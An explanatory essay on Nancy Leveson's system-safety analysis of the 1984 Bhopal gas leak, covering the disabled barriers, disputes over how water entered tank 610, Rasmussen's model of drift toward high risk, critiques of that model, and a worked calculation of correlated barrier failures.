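# Nancy Leveson's analysis of the Bhopal disaster: migration toward high risk and system safety

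## The 1984 gas leak and Leveson's first account in Safeware (1995)

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, the capital of the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, leaked methyl isocyanate (MIC), a poisonous gas. The disaster killed thousands of people and is often called the worst industrial accident in history. Water had got into a storage tank full of MIC, and most of the equipment for cooling, containing or destroying the chemical was switched off, broken or too small.

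Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has used the Bhopal case for three decades. She argues that major accidents result from a slow decline across a whole organisation, and that naming one worker's error as the cause explains little. She discussed Bhopal in her 1995 textbook *Safeware*, and her detailed account is in *Questioning the Foundations of Traditional Safety Engineering*, a chapter of her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Some facts are still disputed, including how the water got in.

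### The plant and the chemical

The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the Union Carbide Corporation of Danbury, Connecticut. It made carbamate pesticides, and from 1980 it also made the MIC that went into them. Its design was similar to that of Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, so engineers often compare the two. Business was poor by 1984, and Ayres and Rohatgi (1987), in *Bhopal*, describe the plant as running at barely half capacity. On the night of the leak, it was storing MIC but not making any.

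MIC is a colourless, pungent liquid, toxic to breathe, swallow or touch. According to the US National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), it boils at 39°C and its vapour is heavier than air, so a leak stays near the ground. With water it turns into methylamine and carbon dioxide and gives off heat:

CH₃NCO + H₂O → CH₃NH₂ + CO₂

In a closed tank, the carbon dioxide raises the pressure, and the heat speeds up the reaction. Warm MIC also reacts with itself. Three molecules join into a ring, trimethyl isocyanurate, and this too releases a lot of heat. Cold storage slows both reactions.

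### The night of 2–3 December

The leak came from tank 610, which held about 42 tonnes of MIC. ARIA (2014), the French government's database of industrial accidents, gives the amount of water that entered the tank as about 500 litres, while the Journal of Petroleum Technology (2014) gives about 200 gallons, or roughly 750 litres. Chloroform from the last distillation run in October already made up 12 to 16 per cent of the contents instead of the usual 0.5 per cent. Chloride from the chloroform most likely corroded the steel tank, and ARIA lists the resulting iron salts among the contaminants that sped up the reaction.

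At 11 p.m. an operator noticed that the pressure in the tank was higher than normal, though still within its working range. The British Health and Safety Executive's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* records a report of an MIC leak near the vent gas scrubber at the same time. Leveson quotes another writer whose list of missed chances includes steps that staff put off "until after the tea break". At 12.15 a.m. MIC was reported in the process area, and by then the pressure was climbing fast. The operator went out to the tank and heard rumbling inside it and a screech from the safety valve. According to ARIA, the temperature reached as much as 200°C and the pressure rose from 0.14 to 3.8 bar, enough to break a rupture disc and then open the valve behind it. The tank did not burst, but more than 40 tons of MIC escaped through the vent system and drifted over the poor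 districts around the plant.

Most people there were asleep. The gas burned their eyes and lungs, and many ran out of their houses into the cloud. Police told people to run, and those who did often breathed in more gas. Lying on the floor indoors with a wet cloth over the face gave good protection, according to the United Nations University, but residents did not know this. Nearly 400,000 people fled the city that night and in the days after.

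Nobody knows how many died. Leveson uses what she calls conservative estimates of 2,000 deaths, 10,000 permanent disabilities and 200,000 injuries, and her death figure is best read as a minimum. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard reference work, gives nearly 2,000 deaths "within a short period", and the National Research Council gives about 3,800 immediate deaths. The *Lessons Learned Database* of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), a British professional body, lists an official toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates above 16,000, and attributes the uncertainty to the unknown population of the shanty town next to the plant. *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), published in the institution's journal, gives over 10,000 dead and about 500,000 exposed. CounterPunch's *The Crime of Union Carbide* (2010), a polemic against the company, gives more than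 20,000 dead. The figures probably differ partly because they cover different periods, since people went on dying of their injuries for years.

### What each protective system was for, and its condition

On paper the plant had defence in depth, several barriers against the same hazard so that one could fail without causing an accident. Union Carbide's director of health and safety, Ron Van Mynen, listed these barriers at a press conference in March 1985. The process safety engineer Kenneth Bloch reproduces the list in *Rethinking Bhopal*, a series on the website of the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity for survivors. It includes refrigeration, a temperature alarm, daily sampling, a spare tank, a scrubber and a flare.

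The refrigeration unit kept the MIC cold enough to react slowly. The plant shut it down in June 1984. Leveson says this was to save money. The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *UCC's Report* points out that June is the peak of summer in Bhopal, when the temperature usually passes 40°C. It also quotes Union Carbide's investigation of March 1985, which put the MIC in tank 610 at 15 to 20°C before the accident. The company's investigators accepted that a colder tank would have "considerably extended the time available for corrective action".

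Sources differ on how cold the tank should have been. Leveson gives a maximum of 5°C, which she attributes to the operating manual. Union Carbide's report gives a requirement of "about 0ºC", and the National Research Council describes normal storage at –10 to 0°C. A 1985 article in the Loss Prevention Bulletin, IChemE's journal, gives 5°C as the limit at the Institute plant. These figures may be compatible, with 0°C as the target and 5°C as the limit. The tank was at least ten degrees too warm by any of them.

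The disagreement over the temperature alarm is harder to explain. The alarm was supposed to sound at 11°C, which made it useless because the MIC was stored well above that temperature. Leveson writes that the managers raised the threshold to 20°C. According to the 1985 article, somebody disconnected the alarm and nobody reset it, and IChemE's database also lists it as disconnected when the refrigeration went out of service. An alarm set to 20°C should still have sounded as the tank heated up, late but perhaps in time for staff to act, while a disconnected one would have given no warning. The engineering reviews agree that it was disconnected, but the 1985 article relied on Union Carbide's report and the later reviews may also derive from it. Staff had also stopped logging the tank's temperature, so a slow rise would not have been recorded.

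The gauges were little help. Bloch, in another part of the series from the Bhopal Medical Appeal (2019), notes that the temperature gauge only read up to 25°C and that its needle was commonly past the end of the scale when the circulation pump failed. If so, the MIC was at times warmer than the 15 to 20°C given in Union Carbide's report. There was no high pressure alarm. A review in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019) says operators thought the pressure gauge was faulty and ignored it, which may partly explain why the 11 p.m. reading did not concern them. The spare tank, E-619, should have been kept empty to take contaminated MIC, but it was not.

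Gas that escaped from the storage tank went first to the vent gas scrubber, a vessel in which caustic soda neutralises MIC. The scrubber was out of service that night, but the National Research Council mentions that the caustic soda was warm the next morning, which suggests that some MIC had reacted with it. Even a working scrubber could not have coped, since by Leveson's figures the gas arrived at nearly two and a half times the pressure the scrubber could take and at least 80°C too hot. These figures are hard to reconcile with a passage she quotes with approval, which lists a working scrubber among the things that would have prevented the severe "explosion".

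The flare tower was meant to burn whatever gas the scrubber let through, but workers had taken it out of service to deal with a corroded pipe. Leveson judges it totally inadequate for 40 tons of MIC even in working order, so repairing the scrubber and the flare would probably have reduced the release without stopping it. Refrigeration, by contrast, would have acted on the liquid before the reaction ran away, and it needed no new equipment, only electricity and coolant.

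The last physical barrier was a water curtain meant to knock down the gas as it came out of the vent stack. The stack was 108 feet (33 metres) high, but the curtain reached only 40 to 50 feet. Jets could reach 115 feet, but only one at a time. The 2019 review gives rounder figures of 10 metres for the curtain and 30 metres for the stack. The National Research Council adds that corrosion had probably weakened the system further.

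The plant's siren went off twenty to thirty times a week for various purposes, so people nearby could not tell a real emergency from a drill. By Leveson's account, staff sounded it that night two hours after they had detected the leak, when almost all the injuries had already happened, and switched it off after five minutes, following company policy. Nobody at the plant notified the police when the release began. When police and reporters telephoned, spokesmen first denied the accident and then claimed that MIC was not dangerous.

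### How the water got in

According to the most widely accepted explanation, a fairly new worker had orders to wash out some clogged pipes and filters as part of routine cleaning. He closed the valves between them and the MIC tanks, but the valves leaked, and nobody had put in a slip blind, a solid disc that blocks the pipe in case a closed valve lets liquid past. On this account, the wash water flowed through the pipework to tank 610.

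This is plausible because the plant routinely flushed its vent pipes with water to clear deposits, according to IChemE's database, and because the tank lacked the nitrogen pressure that normally kept other substances out. The Indian government's scientific committee, chaired by the chemist S. Varadarajan, found that nobody could have pressurised tank 610 after 22 October 1984. It concluded that the contents had been at almost atmospheric pressure since then, "providing opportunities for entry of metal contaminants", in a passage quoted in the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide*. The charity adds that water could also have entered, which is a fair inference, though the committee's sentence is about metal.

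Union Carbide argued that sabotage caused the leak. It claimed that a disgruntled employee, who was not on duty that night, took a pressure gauge off the tank and ran water in through a hose, meaning only to spoil a batch. Ashok Kalelkar made the fullest statement of this argument in a paper he gave in London in 1988. He appeared as an independent consultant, but CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power* points out that he had been on the company's investigation team.

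Two managers had already shown reporters around the plant in December 1985. According to *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*, a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, the works manager, J. Mukund, pointed to a group of pipes by the tank where "it would have been easy" to connect a hose. His colleague S. P. Choudhary said they could find no other explanation. Mukund conceded there was "no direct evidence". Both men had an interest in the answer because they were among the five plant officers police had arrested for causing death by negligence. The parent company also had an interest, because legal experts thought sabotage might reduce its liability.

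The chemical evidence does not settle how the water entered the tank. Chemists reproduced the residue by adding a single slug of water to MIC and chloroform, which is consistent with water from a hose. Fiona Macleod, writing in the Loss Prevention Bulletin in 2014, replies that other routes could have left the same residue. She also discusses a third theory, in which a worker connected a water hose to the tank by mistake. Workers had repeatedly failed to move MIC out of tank 610 because the tank would not hold pressure, and one of them might have tried to connect nitrogen directly and picked up the wrong hose. This would explain a sudden slug of water as well as sabotage does. Pipe washing is still the preferred explanation in the 2019 review in the same journal, which describes certainty as impossible.

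Leveson oversimplifies when she writes that "both Union Carbide and the Indian government" blamed the worker who washed the pipes. She notes that Union Carbide's lawyers argued for sabotage. On the Indian side, Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues (1985), in *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas Leakage*, blamed faulty design and insufficient safety precautions, according to a news report that Sikh Heritage Education reposted; the press release with their report dismissed sabotage as "obviously an afterthought". Lawyers for Madhya Pradesh put the whole blame on Union Carbide, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. The criminal case was against managers and the American company's chairman. Leveson's argument about blaming the worker can still hold, because she says it does not depend on how the water got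 in, but her summary does not reliably report what each side said.

### Safeware

*Safeware*, which Leveson published in 1995 while at the University of Washington, is a book of about 700 pages on how to keep computer-controlled systems from causing accidents. The publisher's description addresses software engineers, system developers and their managers, and urges them to learn to anticipate accidents before a catastrophe forces them to. Software is only part of the subject. According to the contents list in the library catalogue, the book begins with the nature of risk, then covers the history and definitions of system safety, and has a long final part on management, hazard analysis, design and verification. The case histories are in four appendices, and Appendix C covers the chemical industry accidents at Seveso, Flixborough and Bhopal.

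Computers played no part in many of these accidents. In his review for Times Higher Education, *Accidents waiting to happen* (1995), the Oxford computer scientist Jonathan Bowen explained that they were included because readers could learn from the facts of each case whether or not software was involved. He found the accounts factual and lucid. He concluded from them that a disaster normally takes a set of events, and that the "safety culture" of the people involved is usually seriously deficient.

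The chapter on causes is the closest to Leveson's later argument. Its sections cover the concept of causality, flaws in the safety culture, ineffective organisational structure and ineffective technical activities. According to a reader's summary, *Safeware* describes an accident at three levels. The mechanism is what physically happened, such as a car hitting a tree. The conditions are the circumstances that made it possible, such as rain and a car without antilock brakes. The root causes are underlying weaknesses that can also produce other accidents. Most investigators use "root cause" in nearly the opposite sense, for the event at which they stop tracing the chain of events back. *Safeware*'s root causes are closer to what Leveson later calls systemic factors, conditions such as weak oversight that affect many parts of a system at once.

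The same summary includes a warning that engineers who rely on backup equipment count on several unlikely failures not happening together, but the failures turn out to be connected. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, where the failure of the primary O-ring seal created the conditions in which the backup seal also failed.

In Chapter 5, on human error, Leveson asks in one heading whether humans cause most accidents, and in another treats error as a mismatch between the person and the task. The first chapter is about responsibility more broadly. In the assignment *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, she later told her MIT students, who were free to disagree, that she argues there for moving responsibility for controlling risk from individuals to organisations and the public.

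Leveson gives some of the background in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), parts of which she took from *Safeware*. System safety, the discipline she works in, came out of the American missile programmes of the 1950s. The Air Force had been losing aircraft for years, and investigators blamed most of the crashes on pilots. Missiles had no pilots, but four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos within 18 months of entering service. Engineers traced many of the early accidents to design, operations and management, and concluded that they had to look for hazards before building anything. Leveson criticises the chemical industry for often analysing hazards late, when the only alternative to costly design changes is to add protective devices. The scrubber, flare and water curtain at Bhopal were devices of that kind.

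Leveson kept teaching from *Safeware* long after it appeared. MIT's *Readings* for her 2005 course lists the Bhopal appendix among those that students should read at a minimum, and a 2016 class listed by MIT OpenCourseWare covered Bhopal together with accident causality and hindsight bias. The idea of migration toward high risk comes from work later than *Safeware*. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson call Bhopal "a classic example" of it. They cite a 2003 draft of Leveson's next book for the case and a 1997 paper by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen for the idea of drifting toward a boundary.

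## Rasmussen's 1997 model and how Leveson took it up

Jens Rasmussen spent decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. His team there began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous process plants. Accident records led the team to study the people who ran the equipment, then their managers, and finally regulators and lawmakers. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that studying each of these groups separately could not explain large accidents.

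Rasmussen began by observing that people almost never follow written procedures exactly. An instruction usually covers one task in isolation, while workers have several to do at once. Civil servants can even strike by following every rule exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule by doing the job in the usual way. Rasmussen thought this helped to explain why accident reviews name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. He wanted to model what shapes ordinary work rather than list departures from the rules.

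### Boundaries, pressures and drift

The model places the ways an organisation could do its work within three limits: economic failure, a workload that staff cannot accept, and the boundary of safe operation, beyond which ordinary work can lead to an accident. People have a lot of freedom within these limits, because a production target rarely determines how they must meet it.

They use that freedom to experiment, for example by reordering steps or skipping one. Rasmussen compares these small variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Left alone, they would probably cancel out. But managers reward changes that save money, and workers notice which changes save effort, so those changes tend to last. Each may be sensible on its own, but together they move the organisation away from economic failure and overwork, and so toward the boundary of safe operation. Leveson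 calls this migration toward high risk, or drift for short.

Rasmussen drew the model as an enclosed area with the three limits as its edges. A wandering path inside it represents the daily experiments. One arrow, for management pressure, pushes away from economic failure, and another, for least effort, pushes away from excessive workload. A third, for safety campaigns, pushes back against them. A line just inside the safety boundary marks where people believe the limit to be, and the gap between it and the boundary is the margin for error. *Going Solid*, a later paper on patient safety, adds an "operating point" that marks where the organisation is at a given moment.

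Bhopal has examples of both pressures. Switching off the refrigeration saved money, and no longer logging the tank's temperature saved effort.

### Why several barriers hide the drift

Rasmussen argued that defence in depth, though meant to protect against drift, also hides it. When somebody disables one barrier, the saving is immediate, but the loss of protection has no visible effect because the other barriers are still there. He therefore expected such defences to "degenerate systematically through time" wherever the pressure to cut costs dominated.

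It also makes it hard for anyone to judge whether their own decisions are safe, because that depends on which safeguards others have already breached. Shutting down a scrubber for repair is less dangerous if the flare works, but somebody in another department may have shut down the flare.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. In a diagram, he traces the capsizing to poor stability and a changed docking procedure, which resulted from decisions by the shipyard, truck companies, passenger managers and the people who scheduled the ships. Each was trying to save money or time in its own work, and none could easily see how the decisions would combine.

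Rasmussen names Bhopal alongside Zeebrugge, the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England. He says court reports on these accidents show that they were caused by a systematic migration under pressure to cut costs, not by "a coincidence of independent failures and human errors". He gives no details of Bhopal there and refers readers to two of his earlier papers, so this is weaker evidence than his worked example of Zeebrugge.

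The risk calculation depends on the barriers failing independently. Suppose a plant has four barriers and each is out of action a tenth of the time. If they fail independently, all four will be out together one ten-thousandth of the time (0.1⁴). If a single budget cut stops the maintenance of all four, they will be out together far more often, and the calculation will badly understate the risk. Rasmussen wanted plants to keep using such calculations, but to write down the assumptions behind them and use data from daily operation to check that those assumptions still held.

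### Rasmussen's remedies

Widening the margin between normal work and the boundary may not improve safety, because people may use up the extra room. Rasmussen gives radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. A redesign can even reduce safety if it makes the final loss of control more sudden. Rasmussen thinks the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end", because safety campaigns can counter the pressure to save money only while they continue.

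Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to identify the boundary of safe operation explicitly, make it visible to the people working near it, and let them learn to cope there. This could also save money, because working close to a known limit may be safer than relying on a wide margin that shrinks unpredictably. At Bhopal, this approach would have meant giving operators a gauge showing how far the tank was above its temperature limit, and giving managers a running count of the safety barriers out of service.

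Managers can ignore what is visible to them, so Rasmussen also asks whether each decision maker has clear objectives, accurate information, the necessary competence and a real commitment to safety.

### How Leveson used the model

In 2004, Leveson published *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* in the same journal as Rasmussen's paper. She used Bhopal in it to argue against naming a root cause. Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had cut costs in several ways. No single decision had made the plant unsafe, but together the decisions had slowly moved it to a point where "any slight error would lead to a major accident". She wrote that if the worker had fitted the slip blind, something else would have triggered an accident. She then quoted Rasmussen making the same argument about accidents in general.

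Her evidence is a similar leak the year before, which did not have the same catastrophic consequences. This suggests that leaks were likely at the plant, but also that a leak did not have to become a disaster. Her claim about what would have happened is therefore stronger than the evidence for it. Her argument would still hold if she claimed only that fitting the slip blind would have stopped one route for water and left the plant just as vulnerable to the next problem.

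Leveson also emphasises that drift is not random. People are searching for cheaper and easier ways to work, so the direction of change should be predictable and perhaps controllable. This is compatible with Rasmussen's comparison to Brownian motion, because people can experiment haphazardly and still keep the changes that make work cheaper or easier.

Leveson did not adopt all of Rasmussen's ideas. In her view, the model he later developed with Inge Svedung still relied on event chains, concentrated on what happens after a hazard is released, and treated engineering design as an input. She wanted to apply the idea of control to the equipment and its design as well, which led to her own accident model, STAMP. In *Rasmussen's legacy* (2017), she acknowledged his influence and described three applications of his ideas to systems engineering.

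Marais and Leveson tried to describe in more detail how drift works. Their undated paper on archetypes, or recurring patterns of organisational behaviour, was probably written in late 2003, since it discusses the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003 and cites another paper submitted that September. They use system dynamics, a method of modelling change with feedback loops. Reinforcing loops amplify a change, while balancing loops counteract it.

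Their model of complacency is a balancing loop with a delay. It works like this:

1. Accidents are frequent, so the company and its regulators increase oversight.
2. Better training and more inspections reduce the risk, and accidents become rare.
3. People begin to see the oversight as expensive and unnecessary. Budget pressure strengthens this feeling, and they cut it back.
4. Training and inspection decline and the risk rises, but the accident rate stays low for a while.
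5. Accidents eventually increase, and the pressure for oversight returns.

The danger lies in step 4, because a low accident rate makes the cuts look harmless. When accidents return, their connection to the earlier cuts is no longer obvious. Marais and Leveson illustrate this with NASA, which built a strong safety programme after the Apollo launch pad fire of 1967. The inquiry into the 1986 Challenger accident found that the programme had lost some of its effectiveness as people came to see shuttle flights as routine. Marais and Leveson recommend monitoring risk continuously and basing the level of oversight on it instead of on recent accidents.

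The complacency loop differs from Rasmussen's model in one respect, which is that it corrects itself after accidents, while his drift continues in one direction until something counters it. That correction comes too late where the first serious accident can kill thousands. Marais and Leveson do not build a loop for Bhopal, so the reader has to work out which one fits.

Another of their patterns may fit better. When safety falls short of a goal, an organisation can close the gap by improving safety or by lowering the goal. Lowering the goal is quicker, and each reduction makes the next one easier. If managers at Bhopal did raise the threshold of the temperature alarm, as Leveson says, they lowered a goal in this way.

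Marais (2005) gives a more general reason for drift in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised. Organisations measure performance over the short term but can observe safety only indirectly and over the long term. The conflict between performance and safety shrinks when managers look further ahead.

### Testing the model

Rasmussen and Leveson both support the model with cases chosen because they ended in accidents, which is a serious weakness. Many plants face pressure to cut costs, and most never have a disaster. If those plants drift toward high risk as much as Bhopal did, drift does not explain why Bhopal had an accident and they did not. Finding out whether they do requires a comparison with organisations that stayed safe.

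In *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols (1999) made such a comparison in the American nuclear industry. They complained that earlier research had been "confirmatory", because scholars who thought accidents inevitable studied accidents, while scholars who believed in highly reliable organisations studied such organisations. They used an earlier version of Rasmussen's boundaries and measured drift by counting "significant events", which include unplanned releases of radioactivity and the deterioration of important safety equipment.

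One statistical study they review, by Marcus and others (1990), covers 74 plants from 1980 to 1985. When a utility had a low return on its assets, significant events tended to be more frequent at its plants in the following period. The model predicts this, but Marcus and Nichols advise caution because the analysis used many variables and few plants. They also cite Rose, who found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents.

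They then interviewed 24 managers at two plants of similar age with the same reactor technology. One had an excellent safety record and the other was among the most troubled in the country. The good plant had planned ahead for problems, while the troubled one mostly reacted to them. After deep budget cuts, the good plant started to resemble the troubled one. The interviews relied on memories and perceptions, but they show drift at a plant chosen for reasons other than a disaster.

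The same research is evidence that drift need not end in an accident. Plants that had more significant events received more citations for violations from the regulator and changed how they spent their money. Plants on the regulator's watch list raised average spending on operations and maintenance by 77 per cent in the late 1980s, compared with 36 per cent at other plants. No American nuclear plant had a major accident between Three Mile Island in 1979 and the study. Financial pressure can push a plant toward the boundary, but whether it gets there depends heavily on whether anyone notices and has the money and authority to respond.

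Another objection is that, in hindsight, almost any earlier change can look like a step toward the accident, and the boundary may be clear only because somebody has crossed it. Rasmussen partly answers this by saying that engineers can identify in advance the conditions for safe operation of tightly structured systems such as chemical plants, and he cites Leveson's *Safeware* as a review of the methods. He concedes that doing this for less structured work was still a research problem.

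His answer works fairly well for Bhopal. The plant had a temperature limit for MIC and a rule that the spare tank should stay empty, and it had breached both before the leak. But it ran without refrigeration for about six months before the disaster, so breaching one written limit did not bring it to the point where an accident would happen. Nobody could have found that point in the operating manual, because it depended on how many other barriers were not working and on whether water got into the MIC.

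*Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) argues more broadly that saying an organisation drifted assumes somebody departed from a decision already defined as rational and optimal. This criticism applies to anyone who uses "drift" as a politer word for breaking the rules. It applies less to Rasmussen, who objected to judging real work by the official procedure, and whose model *Going Solid* calls "descriptive rather than normative". Even so, his model requires somebody to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable performance.

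The model is also hard to measure. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, points out that the diagram does not specify what to measure, in what units, or where the boundaries lie. He proposes a way to define these for software that retries failed requests. Retries are useful individually, but too many can overload a system, so engineers limit the share of attempts that may be retries.

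In two of Krasnovsky's test runs, retries made up 16.67 per cent of attempts, against a limit of 50 per cent. The share had just fallen in the first run and just risen in the second, so a single reading would not have shown the difference. He then lowered the limits to 20 per cent for the second run. Its calculated distance from the nearest limit fell from 1.394 to 0.193, although the software behaved as before. Distinguishing a change in behaviour from a change in limits helps with the hindsight problem, because an organisation can appear to have drifted when in fact somebody has tightened the standard.

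The faults in these tests were scripted and the limits were administrative. Krasnovsky has not yet shown that crossing those limits leads to a real failure, and he leaves out the organisational pressures that Rasmussen thought caused the drift. Measuring drift at a plant like Bhopal would also require regular records of things such as tank temperature and the condition of each barrier.

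## Leveson's 2011 account: cost-cutting, lost defences and the blamed worker

In *Questioning the Foundations of Traditional Safety Engineering*, Leveson challenges seven common assumptions about safety. She uses Bhopal mainly to criticise event-chain models, which explain an accident as a sequence of events, each causing the next. She returns to Bhopal when discussing probabilistic risk assessment and blame.

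### The six-event chain

Leveson writes the chain for Bhopal roughly as follows:

1. A worker washes pipes without inserting a slip blind.
2. Water leaks into the MIC tank.
3. An explosion occurs.
4. The relief valve opens.
5. MIC escapes into the air.
6. The wind carries it into the populated area around the plant.

The tank did not burst, so "explosion" here must mean the runaway reaction.

The root cause depends on where an investigator stops tracing this chain back. Stopping at event 1 puts the blame on the man washing the pipes. But he had closed the valves, and inserting the slip blind was the maintenance department's job. One step further back, the root cause is that the maintenance worker responsible had not turned up for his shift. Going back further leads to the second-shift supervisor, who should have overseen the washing but whose post management had abolished to save money.

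Ayres and Rohatgi describe another possible stopping point. The night supervisor later checked the maintenance sheet and found a note to wash the pipe but no instruction to insert a slip blind. A maintenance worker who had come in that evening might not have fitted one either.

Where an investigation stops tracing the chain of events affects the remedy. Blaming the pipe washer suggests retraining him, while blaming the lack of a supervisor suggests restoring the post. Leveson thinks even a longer chain would be inadequate, because it can only contain events. It would leave out low morale and pressure to cut costs, which affected much of what happened at the plant.

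### The decline from 1981 to 1984

Leveson traces the decline to financial pressure. Demand for MIC fell sharply after 1981, and the plant began to make losses. Union Carbide pressed its Indian managers to reduce these losses but, she writes, "gave no specific details" on how.

There is little evidence for this. Ayres and Rohatgi, whom Leveson cites for other facts about Bhopal, wrote only that top management was "quite unlikely" to have specified the cuts, since large firms do not run distant plants in detail. Keswani (2010), a Bhopal journalist who had warned of a disaster in 1982, quotes a confidential document from February 1984 that suggests closer involvement. In it, two senior executives of Union Carbide Eastern, the regional office in Hong Kong, discuss a programme that had cut 335 jobs and helped to save $1.25 million in 1983. Sinha (2008), in *Comments by Indra Sinha on the sequence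 of events*, says that American executives ordered the programme. The 1984 document shows that the regional office knew about the job cuts, but the lines Keswani quotes do not mention safety equipment, so they are not evidence that anyone outside India ordered its removal.

According to Leveson, the plant halved its maintenance and operating staff. CounterPunch quotes a 1985 study by Barry Castleman and Prabir Purkayastha that gives a smaller fall in blue-collar jobs, from 850 to 642 over two years, with cuts of up to half in some dangerous operations. Leveson's figure is therefore probably more accurate for parts of the plant than for the whole workforce. Managers also suspended the system for covering absences, so if nobody arrived to take over at the end of a shift, the next shift went unmanned.

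Training declined too. When the plant opened, its operators had the equivalent of two years of college chemistry or chemical engineering, and Union Carbide gave them six months' training. It also flew staff to West Virginia for intensive courses and sent American engineers to inspect the plant. As the losses continued, many skilled workers left for more secure jobs, and the plant replaced them with unskilled workers or not at all. By 1982 Union Carbide had given up direct supervision of safety, though it kept general financial and technical control.

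In May 1982 a team from headquarters found 61 safety and maintenance problems, 30 of them major, according to *Bhopal Lives*. The auditors criticised the cleaning of filters without slip blinds, because leaking valves "could create serious exposures". Cleaning without slip blinds is the first event in Leveson's chain, and the auditors had warned about it two and a half years before the disaster. She writes that the plant made none of the recommended changes, while the works manager, J. Mukund, told *The Times of India* that it had made all of them. Ayres and Rohatgi call his statement much too optimistic but say it is unclear what the plant did, so Leveson's "none" may be too strong. If the pipe-washing explanation is right, though, the plant had not solved the slip blind problem.

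About a year before the leak, the chemical engineer who managed the MIC plant resigned because he disapproved of the falling safety standards. An electrical engineer replaced him.

The plant turned off the refrigeration in June 1984. Keswani puts the saving on refrigerant at $37.68 a day, which is less than $14,000 a year, or about one per cent of what the cost-cutting programme had saved in 1983. A former Union Carbide employee, writing in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, says instead that the plant turned the system off as a safety measure, because the pump that circulated the MIC had leaky seals and one had failed badly. Both explanations may be partly true, since a plant with more money might have replaced the pump.

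Keswani also reproduces an exchange that shows how small economies could accumulate. In August 1984 Mukund asked the plant at Institute whether Bhopal could standardise on asbestos instead of Teflon as a gasket filler, partly to save money. The Institute plant replied that it had made the same substitution without a recorded incident. The exchange is better evidence of how migration toward high risk works than of the parent company's control over daily operations, which Keswani takes it to prove. Mukund had already made the substitution in places, had seen no harm, and asked to extend it. Nobody has shown that the gaskets contributed to the leak.

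### Why Leveson calls the worker a minor player

Leveson concludes that the worker was "only a minor and somewhat irrelevant player in the loss". He did reportedly know that the valves leaked, and he did not check whether anyone had isolated the pipe because he did not consider that his job. But punishing or retraining him would not have repaired the valves, restarted the refrigeration or brought back the supervisor.

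She gives several reasons why investigators blame operators so often. Investigators can usually trace a mechanical failure to an earlier event, but it is harder to do this for a human decision, so the chain of events tends to end at a person. Accident reports record the operator actions that caused harm, but rarely those that prevented it. Operators also have to step in when a situation is already beyond what the designers planned for. Blaming an operator is often less embarrassing for a company than blaming its designers or managers.

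Studies that Leveson cites found that people high in an organisation tend to blame workers for accidents, while people lower down tend to blame the organisation. A dispute at Bhopal fits this pattern. After a phosgene leak killed operator Mohammed Ashraf Khan in December 1981, management said he had ignored safety precautions, while workers blamed the head of the production department, according to CounterPunch. The same bias could affect Leveson's own evidence, because her account of low morale relies partly on what employees believed about their managers.

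Her strongest example comes from aviation. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The cabin floor partly collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the pilot landed safely. Several groups of investigators and engineers recommended changing the design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and made only a small fix. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. The company blamed the baggage handler again, but this time the American regulator ordered changes that eliminated the hazard. When the company blamed the handler in 1972, it left in place the design fault that caused the second accident.

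Leveson's older example is the coupling of railway carriages in the United States. Between 1888 and 1894, coupling accidents killed 16,000 workers and crippled 170,000. Managers blamed the accidents on carelessness and said they could only tell workers to be more careful. Congress required automatic couplers in 1893, and within about three years the death rate fell by 35 per cent.

Ayres and Rohatgi take the opposite view, that human error is "almost always" the cause of accidents at some level. They cite research suggesting that even a skilled operator makes a mistake about once in 1,000 opportunities under the best conditions, and about one time in four in a life-threatening emergency. They infer, correctly, that no design can eliminate error entirely. But the figures also support Leveson, because if conditions can change the error rate about 250-fold, improving them is likely to do more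 good than blaming the person.

### Why the loss of the defences was not a coincidence

Ayres and Rohatgi wrote that the circumstances of the disaster, with so many defences out of service at once, would have seemed "almost prohibitively unlikely" beforehand. Leveson replies that such a combination looks unlikely only to someone who assumes the failures were independent. She argues that they came from the same engineering and management decisions.

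An invented example puts a figure on the difference. If a plant has five barriers, each out of service 10 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, all five will be out together 1 time in 100,000 (0.1⁵). Now suppose that the plant is under a budget squeeze 10 per cent of the time, and that during a squeeze each barrier is out with probability 0.8. For each barrier still to be out 10 per cent of the time overall, it must be out about 2.2 per cent of the time when there is no squeeze:

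(0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.022) ≈ 0.1

The chance that all five are out together is then:

(0.1 × 0.8⁵) + (0.9 × 0.022⁵) ≈ 0.033, or about 1 in 30

This is more than 3,000 times the first answer. An inspector who checked how often each barrier was out of service would not notice the difference, because the figure is 10 per cent in both cases.

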